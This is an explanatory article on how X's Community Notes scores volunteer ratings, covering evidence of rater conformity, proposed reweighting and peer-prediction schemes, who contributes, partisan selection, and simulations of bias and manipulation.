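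The correlation in the second row comes from 1,202 contributors who were active both before and after the cutoff. For each rating these contributors gave between August 2022 and January 2023, the researchers multiplied the rater factor by the note factor to measure how well the note suited the rater's viewpoint. They then checked how closely this product tracked the rating. A correlation of 1 would mean better-suited notes always got better ratings, and 0 would mean no relationship. To test whether the drop could be chance, they shuffled the ratings between the two periods 1,000 times and almost never got a gap as large (p = 0.004).

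The researchers also compared notes on controversial and uncontroversial topics. The share of posts whose first note became Helpful rose for both groups, but in the first twelve weeks after the cutoff it rose 8.8 percentage points more on uncontroversial topics (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). The sorting was rough, because the researchers' classifier left 64% of notes without a topic and agreed with each of two language-model classifiers on only about 11% of the notes that both had sorted. The list of controversial topics includes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo, while climate change is listed as uncontroversial. Still, the change favored uncontroversial topics whichever classifier the researchers used.

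Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes. Among 1,052 contributors active before the cutoff, the share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else (confidence interval 0.8 to 14.3). Their total number of ratings rose by roughly 14% relative to the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

### The conformity model

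To explain these patterns, the researchers built a model in which contributors want to report their own opinion but also want to match the outcome they expect. Both kinds of mismatch cost them something, and the cost grows with the square of the distance. The rating that minimizes the total cost is a weighted average:

report = w × private opinion + (1 − w) × expected consensus

Suppose a contributor thinks a note deserves 0.2 on the scale from 0 (Not Helpful) to 1 (Helpful), but expects others to settle on 0.8. If they weight their own opinion and the consensus equally, w is 0.5 and they report 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, or Somewhat Helpful. If they gave their own opinion nine times the weight of the consensus, they would report 0.26, close to what they think.

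The researchers proved that if everyone rates honestly, the estimated note intercepts approach the true ones as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, at least some intercepts stay wrong however many ratings come in. The proof also assumes that each person rates a random selection of notes, whereas volunteers rate whatever they come across.

Conformity in this model also makes the minority look smaller and less extreme, because the estimated rater factor becomes a weighted average of the person's true position and the average position of all raters. Suppose the average is +0.2, on the majority side, and the two are weighted equally. Someone at −0.6 then appears at −0.2, still in the minority but less extreme, and someone at −0.1 appears at +0.05, on the majority side. Both changes appear in the data.

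The rise in prediction error fits the model less well. If raters give equal weight to their own opinion and their guess about the consensus, and the two are independent and equally noisy, their ratings have half the variance of either one alone and should be easier to predict. With equal weights, the error would rise only if the guesses had more than three times the variance of the opinions. The error may instead have risen because many new raters joined and there was little data for predicting their ratings.

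### Did the rule cause the change?

The rule probably didn't apply to most of the 1,202 contributors for most of the period. BGR reported that existing contributors did not have to earn the right to write until 21 December. All 1,202 were rating before October, and most had probably joined before September. The "after" period ended on 1 January, so the requirement would have covered about 11 of its 92 days, and it made no difference to people who already had enough points. Some may have started watching their score as soon as Twitter introduced it, or guessed that the rule would later apply to them, but that is a weaker incentive than the one in the model.

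Newcomers who began rating between October and January were bound by the rule, but they showed less sign of conforming than early raters. Between late 2022 and early 2023, the share of early raters on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8%, while the newcomers' share barely moved, from 50.3% to 49.5%. The researchers treat the newcomers as a comparison group that didn't live through the change, but the newcomers had needed five points from their first day. If needing points pushed people toward the majority, few newcomers should have been on the minority side, but about half were. They may have come from a different part of the public. The size of the early raters' shift also depends on the software. When the researchers reran the analysis with part of X's 2025 code, the shift shrank from 6.6 to 3.0 percentage points.

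Even before October, contributors had a reason to agree with the outcome. The dates in the Community Notes guide suggest that the Rater Helpfulness Score was in use by May 2022. The comparison is therefore between a program with one reward for agreement and a program with two.

The topic comparison has a different problem. Twitter relaxed the standard for Helpful at about the same time, as the researchers mention in a footnote. Their comparison assumes that, without Rating Impact, the Helpful share would have risen equally in both groups of topics, but a lower standard need not help both equally. If 6% of notes in each group met the old standard, and another 13% of uncontroversial notes but only 6% of controversial ones fell just short of it, lowering the standard would raise the shares to 19% and 12%. That is close to what they observed, without anyone rating differently. This is plausible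 because bridging gives divisive notes low intercepts, so a small change in the standard wouldn't make them Helpful. However, it can't explain the shift in rater factors.

The audience and the contributors were changing too. Notes opened to all US users on 6 October, five days after the researchers' cutoff, according to *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Wirtschafter and Majumder, 2023). Contributors could then see more often which notes had already succeeded, and people tend to follow a visible verdict even without a reward. By February 2023, 27,000 contributors had taken part.

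Elon Musk bought Twitter in the same weeks, and Poynter (2022) reported in early November that he had endorsed the program. Wirtschafter and Majumder found that contributors often wrote notes about the takeover, and that the gap between liberal and conservative users in how many notes their posts received shrank from more than 25 points to about 12. They attribute this partly to the larger pool of contributors. Half of the newcomers were on the minority side, so they can't have reduced its share directly. But the model places every rater relative to all the others, so a new mix of people and posts can change an existing contributor's factor even if that person rates as before.

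Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, calling the topic comparisons descriptive and writing that these "do not by themselves identify the mechanism". A sharper test would compare people who joined just before the September rule with those who joined just after it. Another would follow contributors' ratings past their fifth point, when anyone who had conformed to earn the right to write could stop.

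### Where the incentive is weakest

One assumption of the conformity model is that people give the expected consensus more weight on controversial notes. But the scoring rule gives them less reason to do so, because the most divisive notes usually stay at Needs More Ratings and so don't affect anyone's score.

The table shows the expected change in Rating Impact for two invented notes, including the double penalty for a wrong Helpful rating.

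| Note | Chance of becoming Helpful | Chance of becoming Not Helpful | Expected points for rating it Helpful | Expected points for rating it Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 4% | 4% | 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04 | 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 |
| Uncontroversial | 50% | 10% | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |

Someone who dislikes the uncontroversial note gives up 0.70 points by saying so. On the divisive note, people give up at most 0.04 points by rating honestly. The rule therefore gives people little reason to misreport their views on divisive notes but a good reason to skip them.

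The shift in subjects is therefore the finding that fits the rule best. The rule doesn't explain why minority raters moved away from controversial notes more than others did, because a divisive note earns neither camp any points. Effort may also matter. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters avoid claims that are hard to check, partly because they expect others to do the work and partly because they must judge whether their opponents will accept the note. This explanation doesn't depend on Rating Impact, but Rating Impact doesn't counter the problem, because it rewards easy and hard notes equally.

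### The case for rewarding agreement

Twitter said it introduced the rule to keep note quality high and to encourage people to write and rate "in a thoughtful way". It later claimed that quality had risen sharply, but any rise is as hard to attribute to the rule as the conformity the researchers found.

The platform's argument also rests on the need for some kind of test. Without one, anyone with a suitable account could start writing notes on the day they joined, and other contributors would have to spend time rejecting the bad ones. Social Media Today expected the rule to weed out people who wanted to push their own bias. Someone who joined only to defend a favorite influencer would rate every critical note Not Helpful, lose a point each time one became Helpful, and probably never be able to write notes.

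But the rule does little about organized rating, because people with no points can still rate. The Rater Helpfulness Score is the relevant protection against appeals like the ones the Columbia Journalism Review found on Telegram. It also rewards agreement, so a platform that removed every such reward would lose one of its defenses against coordinated groups.

The platform could also interpret the falling correlation as good news. When it was 0.792, contributors were rating largely according to whether a note suited their viewpoint, and by the time it fell to 0.525, viewpoint mattered less. This could happen if minority raters were copying the majority, but also if contributors of all views had learned to approve good notes that went against their own side, as Twitter wanted. Researchers can't tell learning from conforming using the ratings alone. They would need to know what contributors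 privately thought, for example by asking a sample of them to rate notes with no score attached.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

The researchers propose to stop judging contributors by whether they match the outcome. Under their method, a rater counts for more if the model can predict their ratings well from their viewpoint and leniency:

1. Fit X's usual model.
2. For each rating, subtract the predicted value from the actual one.
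3. For each rater, average the squares of these differences. This is the rater's variance.
4. Fit the model again, giving each rater a weight of 1 divided by their variance.

This is inverse-variance weighting, which the diligence scorer's graded weights resemble. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 25. A rater whose ratings typically differ by 0.4 has a variance of 0.16 and a weight of 6.25, so the first rater counts four times as much.

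This method doesn't penalize consistent dissent. The two opponents of the tax note in the first example rated it exactly as the model predicted for their camp, so their variance wouldn't rise even if the note later became Helpful. Under Rating Impact, each would then lose a point.

The method gives less weight to people whose disagreement doesn't follow the main divide. A model based only on viewpoint and leniency would often mispredict the strict raters' ratings. Suppose 40% of the notes everyone rates have no links, and all raters approve 90% of the notes with links. A strict rater's variance would then be nearly twice that of an ordinary rater, and their ratings would count for a little over half as much. That is still better than the current filter, which excludes their ratings.

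The researchers tested the method on Community Notes data from mid-2023 to June 2024, using the model fitted each week to predict the next week's ratings. The average error was 5.73% lower than with X's basic model, and the median error was 27.99% lower. The typical prediction therefore improved a lot, but the large errors that pull up the average probably shrank much less. They argue that better predictions would let X decide on a note after fewer ratings, and so show notes sooner. They cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, and less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours.

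These gains are in predicting ratings, which is different from choosing accurate notes. In theory, no other set of weights gives less noisy intercepts in large samples, but this guarantee holds only if contributors rate honestly. The researchers leave open whether people would rate more honestly under the new rule. The rule could even give partisans a new incentive to vote with their camp every time, since that is the easiest way for them to be predictable.

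*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) starts from a similar criticism, that X treats all raters as "equally informative about note quality once ideology is accounted for". It draws on work from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each worker's pattern of errors, such as how often they answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", without knowing any of the correct answers.

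### Peer prediction

Unlike these methods, which change how much a rating counts, peer prediction directly rewards people for telling the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for cases where nobody can check the right answer. It uses one contributor's rating to forecast another's, and rewards the first contributor more the more accurate the forecast is.

Suppose that half of all notes are good and half are poor. Contributors privately like a good note 90% of the time and a poor one 60% of the time. Anna dislikes a note. Her dislike makes the note more likely to be poor, but by Bayes' rule there is still a 66% chance that Ben, another contributor, likes it. If the program rewarded Anna for agreeing with Ben, she would do better to say she likes it.

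Under peer prediction, the program uses Anna's rating to forecast whether Ben will like the note. If she reports that she dislikes it, the program forecasts a 66% chance that he likes it. If she claims to like it, the forecast is 78%. Her score is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, with Ben's answer counting as 1 if he likes the note and 0 if he doesn't. Anna believes that the true chance is 66%, so she expects a higher score for an honest report (0.776) than for a false one (0.761), even though she expects to be in the minority.

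The gap between the two scores is small, and the method needs several things that Community Notes lacks. The program needs to be given the rates at which people like good and poor notes, and in a divided pool those rates would differ by camp. Ben must also answer honestly. If everyone agreed to call every note helpful, nobody would gain by being the first to tell the truth. Later researchers have tried to remove some of these requirements. In 2004, Drazen Prelec had already proposed a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and a guess at how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people guessed. That would add a question to every rating, and volunteers would have to trust a score that few of them could work out.

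## Who actually writes and rates?

The scoring rules can only use the ratings people choose to give. Contributors select themselves in three stages, by deciding whether to sign up, whether to keep taking part, and which notes to write or rate. At each stage, some kinds of people are more likely than others to take part. The group that rates a particular note may therefore differ a lot from X's users, who already differ from the public.

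Most contributors only rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) counted about 1.3 million people who had rated at least one note by December 2025. In a typical month, about 605,000 people rate notes but only about 40,000 write one, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Wikipedia has about seven times as many monthly editors as Community Notes has monthly writers.

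### Who signs up

X publishes the ratings under pseudonymous IDs and doesn't release contributors' age, sex, education or income. No published survey appears to compare contributors with X's users or with the public, so nobody outside X can say how representative they are.

Little is known about why people join, either. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues note that researchers can't contact contributors because they use pseudonyms, and suggest approaching those who identify themselves voluntarily. That would add more self-selection, since people who talk openly about writing notes may not be typical. X could survey its contributors without revealing who they are. The pseudonyms seem worth keeping, since Mohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that contributors wrote more often, and more neutrally, after the program stopped linking their notes to their X profiles.

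Outsiders can observe which languages contributors write in. By January 2025, contributors had written notes in 103 languages, but only 16% of authors had used more than one, so each language depends mostly on its own volunteers. Among 2.33 million notes, Andreou and Sirivianos found 1,921 in Greek script and 2,540 in Hindi. Their method misses Hindi speakers who write in English or in Latin letters, but the Hindi count is still tiny for one of the world's most widely spoken languages.

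A shortage of raters can keep notes from the public even if the people who rate them like them. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and 7.8% of them were Helpful, compared with 10.9%. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated that if Greek notes had the same spread of rating counts as notes overall, 11.7% would be Helpful, about the same as the global rate. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the shortage, because notes that become public also attract more ratings.

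### Who keeps writing

Most people who write a note stop within a year. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of authors from the first half of 2023 were still writing a year later, and 29% two years later. The one-year figure fell to 40% for people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, and to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024. The program was expanding to new countries in this period, so later groups may have included more people who were merely curious.

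The writers who stay produce most of what the public sees. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote 32% of all Helpful notes, and the top 7.5% wrote half. Much of this concentration may come from some people writing more notes, not necessarily better ones. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that the top 10% of authors wrote 58% of all notes, whether Helpful or not.

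Writers might be leaving because so few of their notes reach the public. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the share of notes that become Helpful had been falling since May 2024. A stricter rule may explain part of the later decline. From March 2025, a note needed at least ten ratings from people with different viewpoints to become Helpful.

To test whether publication keeps people writing, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing first-time authors whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should be similar in skill and motivation, so if the published authors are clearly more likely to write again, publication is probably the reason.

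The first version of the paper reported that having a note published made writers about five percentage points more likely to write a second one (p = 0.04). Mohammadi and colleagues repeat that figure, but the revised paper no longer supports it. The first analysis treated every note with a final score below 0.40 as unpublished, although scores change over time and X lets a public note keep its status with a score as low as 0.39. Of notes that ended up between 0.39 and 0.40, 78% had been public at some point. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 9.6 points, but the confidence interval ran from −3.3 to 23.5, so the true effect could be zero.

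About 69% of authors whose notes fell just below the threshold for publication wrote another note. In May 2025 an outage briefly hid all notes from the public, and the number of active contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Either many contributors care about something besides publication or they didn't notice the outage.

If publication does affect whether writers stay, the program would gradually lose those who cover contested subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud became Helpful, and so were shown to the public, compared with 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration.

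AI writers are changing the mix of authors. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the think tank R Street, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Each account averaged about 1,300 notes in seven months, while the average author in the data of Mohammadi and colleagues wrote about seven in four years. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became Helpful, more than twice the human rate. Indicator later estimated that AI bots write half of all notes. The AI share may have grown quickly, or the two counts may measure different things.

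### How much the busiest contributors do

Researchers often describe concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 if one person does almost everything. It equals the sum of the gaps in contributions between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times the total number of contributions.

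Suppose five raters give 2, 5, 13, 30 and 150 ratings, for a total of 200. The differences between the ten pairs of raters add up to 642, so the Gini coefficient is 642 / (5 × 200), or about 0.64.

The table shows how unevenly contributors share the work on Community Notes.

| Activity | Who counts | Gini coefficient | Share of the busiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (Nudo and colleagues) | Everyone who had rated by December 2025 | 0.78 | Top 20% gave about 80% |
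| Ratings (Andreou and Sirivianos) | Raters with ten or more ratings, June 2026 | 0.718 | Top 1% gave 23.1%, top 10% gave 61.5% |
| Notes (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | All authors up to July 2025 | 0.68 | Top 10% wrote 58% |

The two figures for ratings differ mainly because Andreou and Sirivianos left out people with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. In the five-rater example, dropping the two people with 2 and 5 ratings lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.64 to 0.47 without any change in behavior. The higher figure is the better description of everyone who has ever taken part, since the lower one covers only the people whose ratings the model uses. Andreou and Sirivianos also used data from about six months later, but this probably matters less, because Nudo and colleagues found that the yearly figure had stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 since 2022.

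In both studies, a small group gave most of the ratings. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, the top 1%, about 10,700 people, gave roughly 4,600 ratings each, while the bottom 90% gave about 85 each.

Mohammadi and colleagues found one account that had written 33,186 notes, about 2% of all notes in the program's first four years. The account appears to be automated. It flagged cryptocurrency scams and always linked to the same antivirus website, which became the fourth most cited source in English-language notes.

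### Choosing which posts and notes to judge

Volunteers often choose to check their political opponents. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied this during the pilot in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022). They combined Twitter's records of notes and ratings with the tweets and estimated contributors' politics using methods from earlier research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact Checking Program Birdwatch*. Contributors were more likely to judge opponents' posts negatively and rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Partisanship often predicted their judgments better than the content did.

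Volunteers can be partisan about which posts they check and still be right about most of them. The researchers asked professional fact-checkers to review 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged, and in 86% of cases at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading, according to MIT Sloan, where the three worked. The sample is small, and one fact-checker's agreement is a low bar.

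Martel (2024) warned that partisans may flag content because it comes from the other side, not because it is inaccurate, especially where people choose what to check. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a later study by Martel and others in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as other people did, without a notable drop in quality.

Partisan choices are still visible in recent data. Andreou and Sirivianos matched 1.97 million notes to 298,833 authors who had also rated notes, and found that 71.2% of notes fell on the author's own side of the main line of disagreement, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 9.4% of raters with a strong position on either side regularly wrote notes close to the middle. Subject matter may explain part of the pattern, because people tend to write and rate notes on the same topics and the model infers their viewpoint partly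 from those ratings.

Some contributors write notes to defend a post. They often begin these notes with "NNN", for "note not needed", and argue that the post is an opinion or needs no correction. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 69% of posts with more than one note had conflicting notes on whether the post was misleading.

### Which party's posts receive notes

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading. They inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

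| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Share of Helpful notes | 70% | 30% |
| Proposed notes that became Helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |

Republicans therefore received 2.3 times as many Helpful notes as Democrats. The gap in the last row remained when the researchers accounted for the post's topic and the author's follower count. Proposed notes alone are a poor guide to accuracy. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 became Helpful.

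The researchers considered whether the gap could be explained by who uses X or who contributes to Community Notes. In a sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the Republican share had risen since Musk bought the platform. The researchers argue that if Democrats were overrepresented among contributors, they might propose too many notes on Republican posts, but bridging should then shrink the imbalance. Instead it grew, with Republican posts receiving 60% of proposed notes and 70% of those rated Helpful.

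This is a good argument against the idea that Democrats simply outnumbered Republicans among contributors. It is weaker against self-selection within each party. Suppose conservatives who trust mainstream news sources are more likely than other conservatives to join and keep rating. Notes on Republican posts could then win support from both sides more easily than if X chose conservative raters at random. Researchers can't test this with the public data. Still, earlier studies using professional fact-checkers also found that Republicans shared more misinformation, so the direction of the gap is probably right even if its size depends partly on who volunteers.

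### How partisan the busiest raters are

Nudo and colleagues studied how the most active raters choose what to rate. They used the same sample of notes, which had 18.2 million ratings, about a tenth of the total. They found that raters kept returning to posts by the same people. On the curve they fitted to the data, someone who has given 1,000 ratings has judged notes on posts by about 340 authors, compared with about 590 when the researchers randomly shuffled the authors among the posts.

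This doesn't show that raters deliberately targeted particular people, since they repeatedly see posts by the accounts they follow. Either way, a few raters may influence the outcome for one author's posts.

The researchers also scored the political leaning of each rater with at least 30 ratings, from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). Rating a critical note Helpful counted against the party of the post's author, and rating it Not Helpful counted in that party's favor. Suppose someone rates 20 critical notes on Democrats' posts, 15 of them Helpful, and 20 on Republicans' posts, 8 of them Helpful, and rates the rest Not Helpful. That makes 15 ratings against Democrats and 5 in favor, and 8 against Republicans and 12 in favor. The rater's score is (15 − 5 + 12 − 8) / 40 = 0.35, which leans Republican.

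The median rater scored −0.11, a slight Democratic lean, but the busiest tenth leaned Republican and was more divided. The researchers measured the division by fitting two peaks to the scores and comparing the distance between them with their width. A value above 2 means two distinct camps. The value was about 2.8 among the least active raters and 4.2 among the most active. Some of this rise may be statistical, because scores based on more ratings are less noisy, which narrows each peak.

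The small average leans are hard to interpret. Since 60% of the notes in this sample were on Republicans' posts, a rater who rejects 70% of all notes regardless of party would score +0.08 and appear to lean slightly Republican. But a rater who rejected every note would only score +0.20, so strictness can't explain scores near either end of the scale.

### What happens without the busiest raters

To find out how much the most active raters affect the results, Nudo and colleagues ran X's published scoring code repeatedly, each time leaving out more of those raters. They kept the notes and everyone else's ratings the same.

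When they removed only the ten busiest raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes (about 3%) lost that status, and another 7,768 notes stopped being Not Helpful. When they removed the 10,000 busiest, the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%. The overlap is the number of notes that were Not Helpful in both runs divided by the number that were Not Helpful in at least one. If the two sets were equally large, this would mean that about 82% of the Not Helpful notes kept that status.

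The researchers conclude that the system is "structurally unstable", but their result for 10,000 raters is less surprising than it sounds. Their preprint puts this group at about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is 0.77%. Judging by Andreou and Sirivianos's figures, the group probably gave around a fifth of all ratings, and most rating systems would change many of their results after losing that much data. The preprint also doesn't report the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to these particular people.

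Lost volume is less likely to explain the result for the ten busiest raters. Each would have had to decide the status of about 460 Helpful notes on average, which is plausible for someone who has rated many thousands, since some notes have few ratings and are just above the threshold. But the simulation also rescored notes whose status X had already locked, so more notes could change than on the live system. It also assumes that nobody else would have rated the notes instead, though on X other contributors might have found some of them in the "Needs Your Help" tab.

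## Can the algorithm correct for an unrepresentative pool?

If one camp of volunteers is much larger than the other, bridging makes up for the imbalance. The 18 supporters of the tax note, for example, couldn't outvote its two opponents. But the model uses only the ratings of people who joined and chose to rate, so it can't supply the opinions of people who stayed away or account for disagreements that never show up in the ratings.

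### Who speaks for each camp

Raters from one political camp may differ from the rest of that camp. Suppose a note corrects a conservative politician's post and links to a national newspaper. The note is approved of by 90% of liberals and 90% of conservatives who trust such newspapers, but only 20% of other conservatives. Conservatives who trust the newspapers are also more eager to join, so they make up 70% of conservative contributors but only 30% of conservative users.

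| Who rates | Conservative approval | Liberal approval | Note intercept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 69% | 90% | about 0.50 | Helpful |
| A cross-section of users | 41% | 90% | about 0.36 | Needs More Ratings |

As with the tax note, the intercept is roughly the average of the two approval rates, minus a global intercept of 0.3. X would publish the note as one that both sides accept, although 59% of conservative users reject it. Admitting more contributors of the same kind wouldn't help. Nudo and colleagues found that the busiest raters are more divided than the rest, so they may also block notes that most people in both parties would accept.

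The model can also miss a divide. Suppose 95% of city dwellers but only 30% of farmers approve of a note about wolves. If only city dwellers rate it, its intercept is about 0.65 and its factor is near zero, so it looks like a note that everyone accepts. If farmers also rated it, as the other camp, the intercept would be about 0.33. Nothing in the ratings shows that the farmers are missing.

X allows for some differences between groups by fitting the same model to separate subsets of the ratings. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), one model covers places where the program is well established, such as the United States, another covers places where it launched recently, and others cover particular topics. A topic model could detect a divide over a war that doesn't follow the usual political line, but it still depends on whoever rated notes on that topic. X also accepts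 the ratings of very few people as evidence of what a camp thinks. Under a rule from February 2025, three raters from each side can be enough to make a note Not Helpful, if the average rating is at most 0.4 on each side and at most 0.3 across the two.

### A line of disagreement in thirteen countries

Twitter developed the model in the United States, where a single left–right line describes much of the political disagreement online. That line might not capture what divides people in other countries. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested this on 1.45 million notes and 133 million ratings. They re-estimated X's model, then separately estimated the political positions of X accounts from which members of parliament they follow.

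In all 13 countries studied, including Japan, Brazil, Poland and Israel, the model's line matched the main political divide on X. In the US, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. The match held when the researchers accounted for a second divide, over trust in elites and institutions. Contributors also seem to be spread across countries roughly as users are. Within the European Union, the correlation between a country's number of contributors and its number of active users was 0.82.

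This is good evidence that the pool reproduces the main disagreement among X users who follow politics. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the researchers could estimate political positions only for accounts that followed at least three members of parliament. People with little interest in politics are missing from the comparison, and they are probably scarce among contributors too. The researchers also left out countries with fewer than 1,000 accounts that had both a known political position and a post with a proposed note. These are probably the countries with the fewest raters.

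The better the model identifies the main divide, the more reliably it withholds notes that fall on one side. The researchers compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
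| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates divisive content by design. They didn't check whether the withheld notes were accurate, so part of the gap could come from weaker notes about elections. But good notes also fail. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) describes a false claim that a late batch of 24,000 votes contained none for the conservative challenger, Spencer Pratt. One post that repeated it got 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes to correct the claim, but none of the notes became Helpful, because raters couldn't agree even on facts that anyone could verify.

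A representative pool can correct a false picture of what people think, but it might not have helped in Los Angeles. If the public was as divided as the raters over whether officials had counted the votes honestly, a random sample of Americans would have split over the same notes.

### Simulated raters

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so it is hard to count the algorithm's mistakes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated both notes and raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a political slant, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They generated ratings from these values, with some randomness, and ran X's published algorithm on them. They then compared its decisions with those the true values would have produced.

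They measured four kinds of error. The last column of the table shows them for an invented set of 1,000 notes, of which 300 are truly helpful. The algorithm publishes 200 notes, 160 of them helpful and 40 not.

| Error | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay unpublished | 140 of 300, or 47% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 40 of 200, or 20% |
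| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 40 of 700, or 6% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 140 of 800, or 18% |

Suppression and pollution matter most to readers, who don't see the good notes that X holds back and aren't told which published notes are bad. Infiltration can look low simply because most notes are unhelpful and most stay unpublished.

The algorithm did very well in an ideal case with 2,000 notes and 2,000 raters, no political camps, and a rating from every rater on every note. It suppressed 1.3% of helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The researchers then tested more realistic conditions, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X. The algorithm suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes in every version they tried, even though all the raters were honest.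 The researchers had also changed how much the notes varied in helpfulness, but much of the increase probably came from thinner data. The average note had about 92 ratings instead of 2,000, and many had far fewer.

The errors depended heavily on who rated and what they chose to rate. Suppression rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency, and almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful when the notes were highly polarized. People's preference for rating notes from their own side raised both suppression and pollution, which is the most relevant result for a volunteer program. The researchers measured this preference as twice the share of ratings that go to notes on the rater's own side, minus 1, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that people rate only their own side's notes. If people chose which notes to rate as one-sidedly as authors choose what to write (71.2% on their own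 side), the measure would be about 0.42.

When the simulated raters preferred notes from the other side, both errors fell, though suppression stayed high. X could therefore improve its results by steering people toward such notes, without admitting anyone new.

The simulation doesn't directly test an unrepresentative pool, because the two camps were always the same size and no group was missing. The raters also behaved according to the same equation that X's model assumes, which real people may not do. These conditions made the test easier for the algorithm. However, the test may have understated how well X's current system works, since it covered only the basic model and the filter on raters, without the topic models and other rules that X has added.

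Truong and colleagues also added raters who deliberately voted down helpful notes. A minority of 5–20% could keep targeted notes from the public. X's filter removed these raters while they were rare, but in large enough numbers they shifted the results that the filter uses to judge everyone. The circularity in the Rater Helpfulness Score therefore becomes dangerous when many people join to block notes. Isabel Holmes of the Center for Countering Digital Hate suggested in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Get Noted* (2025) that X should probably have a smaller group of contributors that it vets. That might keep out saboteurs, but it would also give X more say over whose views count, which the program's designers wanted to avoid.

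### When other raters arrive

The people who rate a note before it becomes public differ from those who rate it afterwards. Once X displays the note under the post, contributors who follow the post's author are more likely to see it, and some will be annoyed.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that became Helpful between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost that status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on political or health posts, posts by influential accounts, or posts by left-leaning rather than right-leaning authors.

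The researchers counted each note's ratings in 15-minute intervals before and after it appeared, and sorted raters by how often they had agreed with the note's author in the past. Ratings rose sharply once the note was public. Contributors who usually agreed with the author added more favorable ratings, while those who usually disagreed added more unfavorable ones. The researchers then estimated what would have happened without this polarization, and found that these unfavorable ratings explained a substantial part of the disappearances.

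The notes that disappeared had about 200 ratings each by the end, compared with about 175 for the notes that stayed, so they weren't short of raters. They may have been lost to a partisan backlash, or the early raters may have given a misleading impression of agreement, which later raters corrected by adding missing views. Chuai and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because they didn't check which of the lost notes were accurate. Under either explanation, the early raters were a poor guide to what the rest of the pool would think.

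X now waits a minimum time before a note that meets the criteria becomes Helpful, and shows contributors a preview of the note in the meantime. This gives more people a chance to rate it, but they still choose whether to do so.

### A random check inside the pool

X also uses random selection to check its volunteers' decisions. Community Notes presented the rule as a defense against manipulation when announcing it. The rule applies when a note that would otherwise be rated Helpful gets "a significantly lower score from randomly-sampled raters". X can then withhold the note, even though the contributors who found it on their own approved of it.

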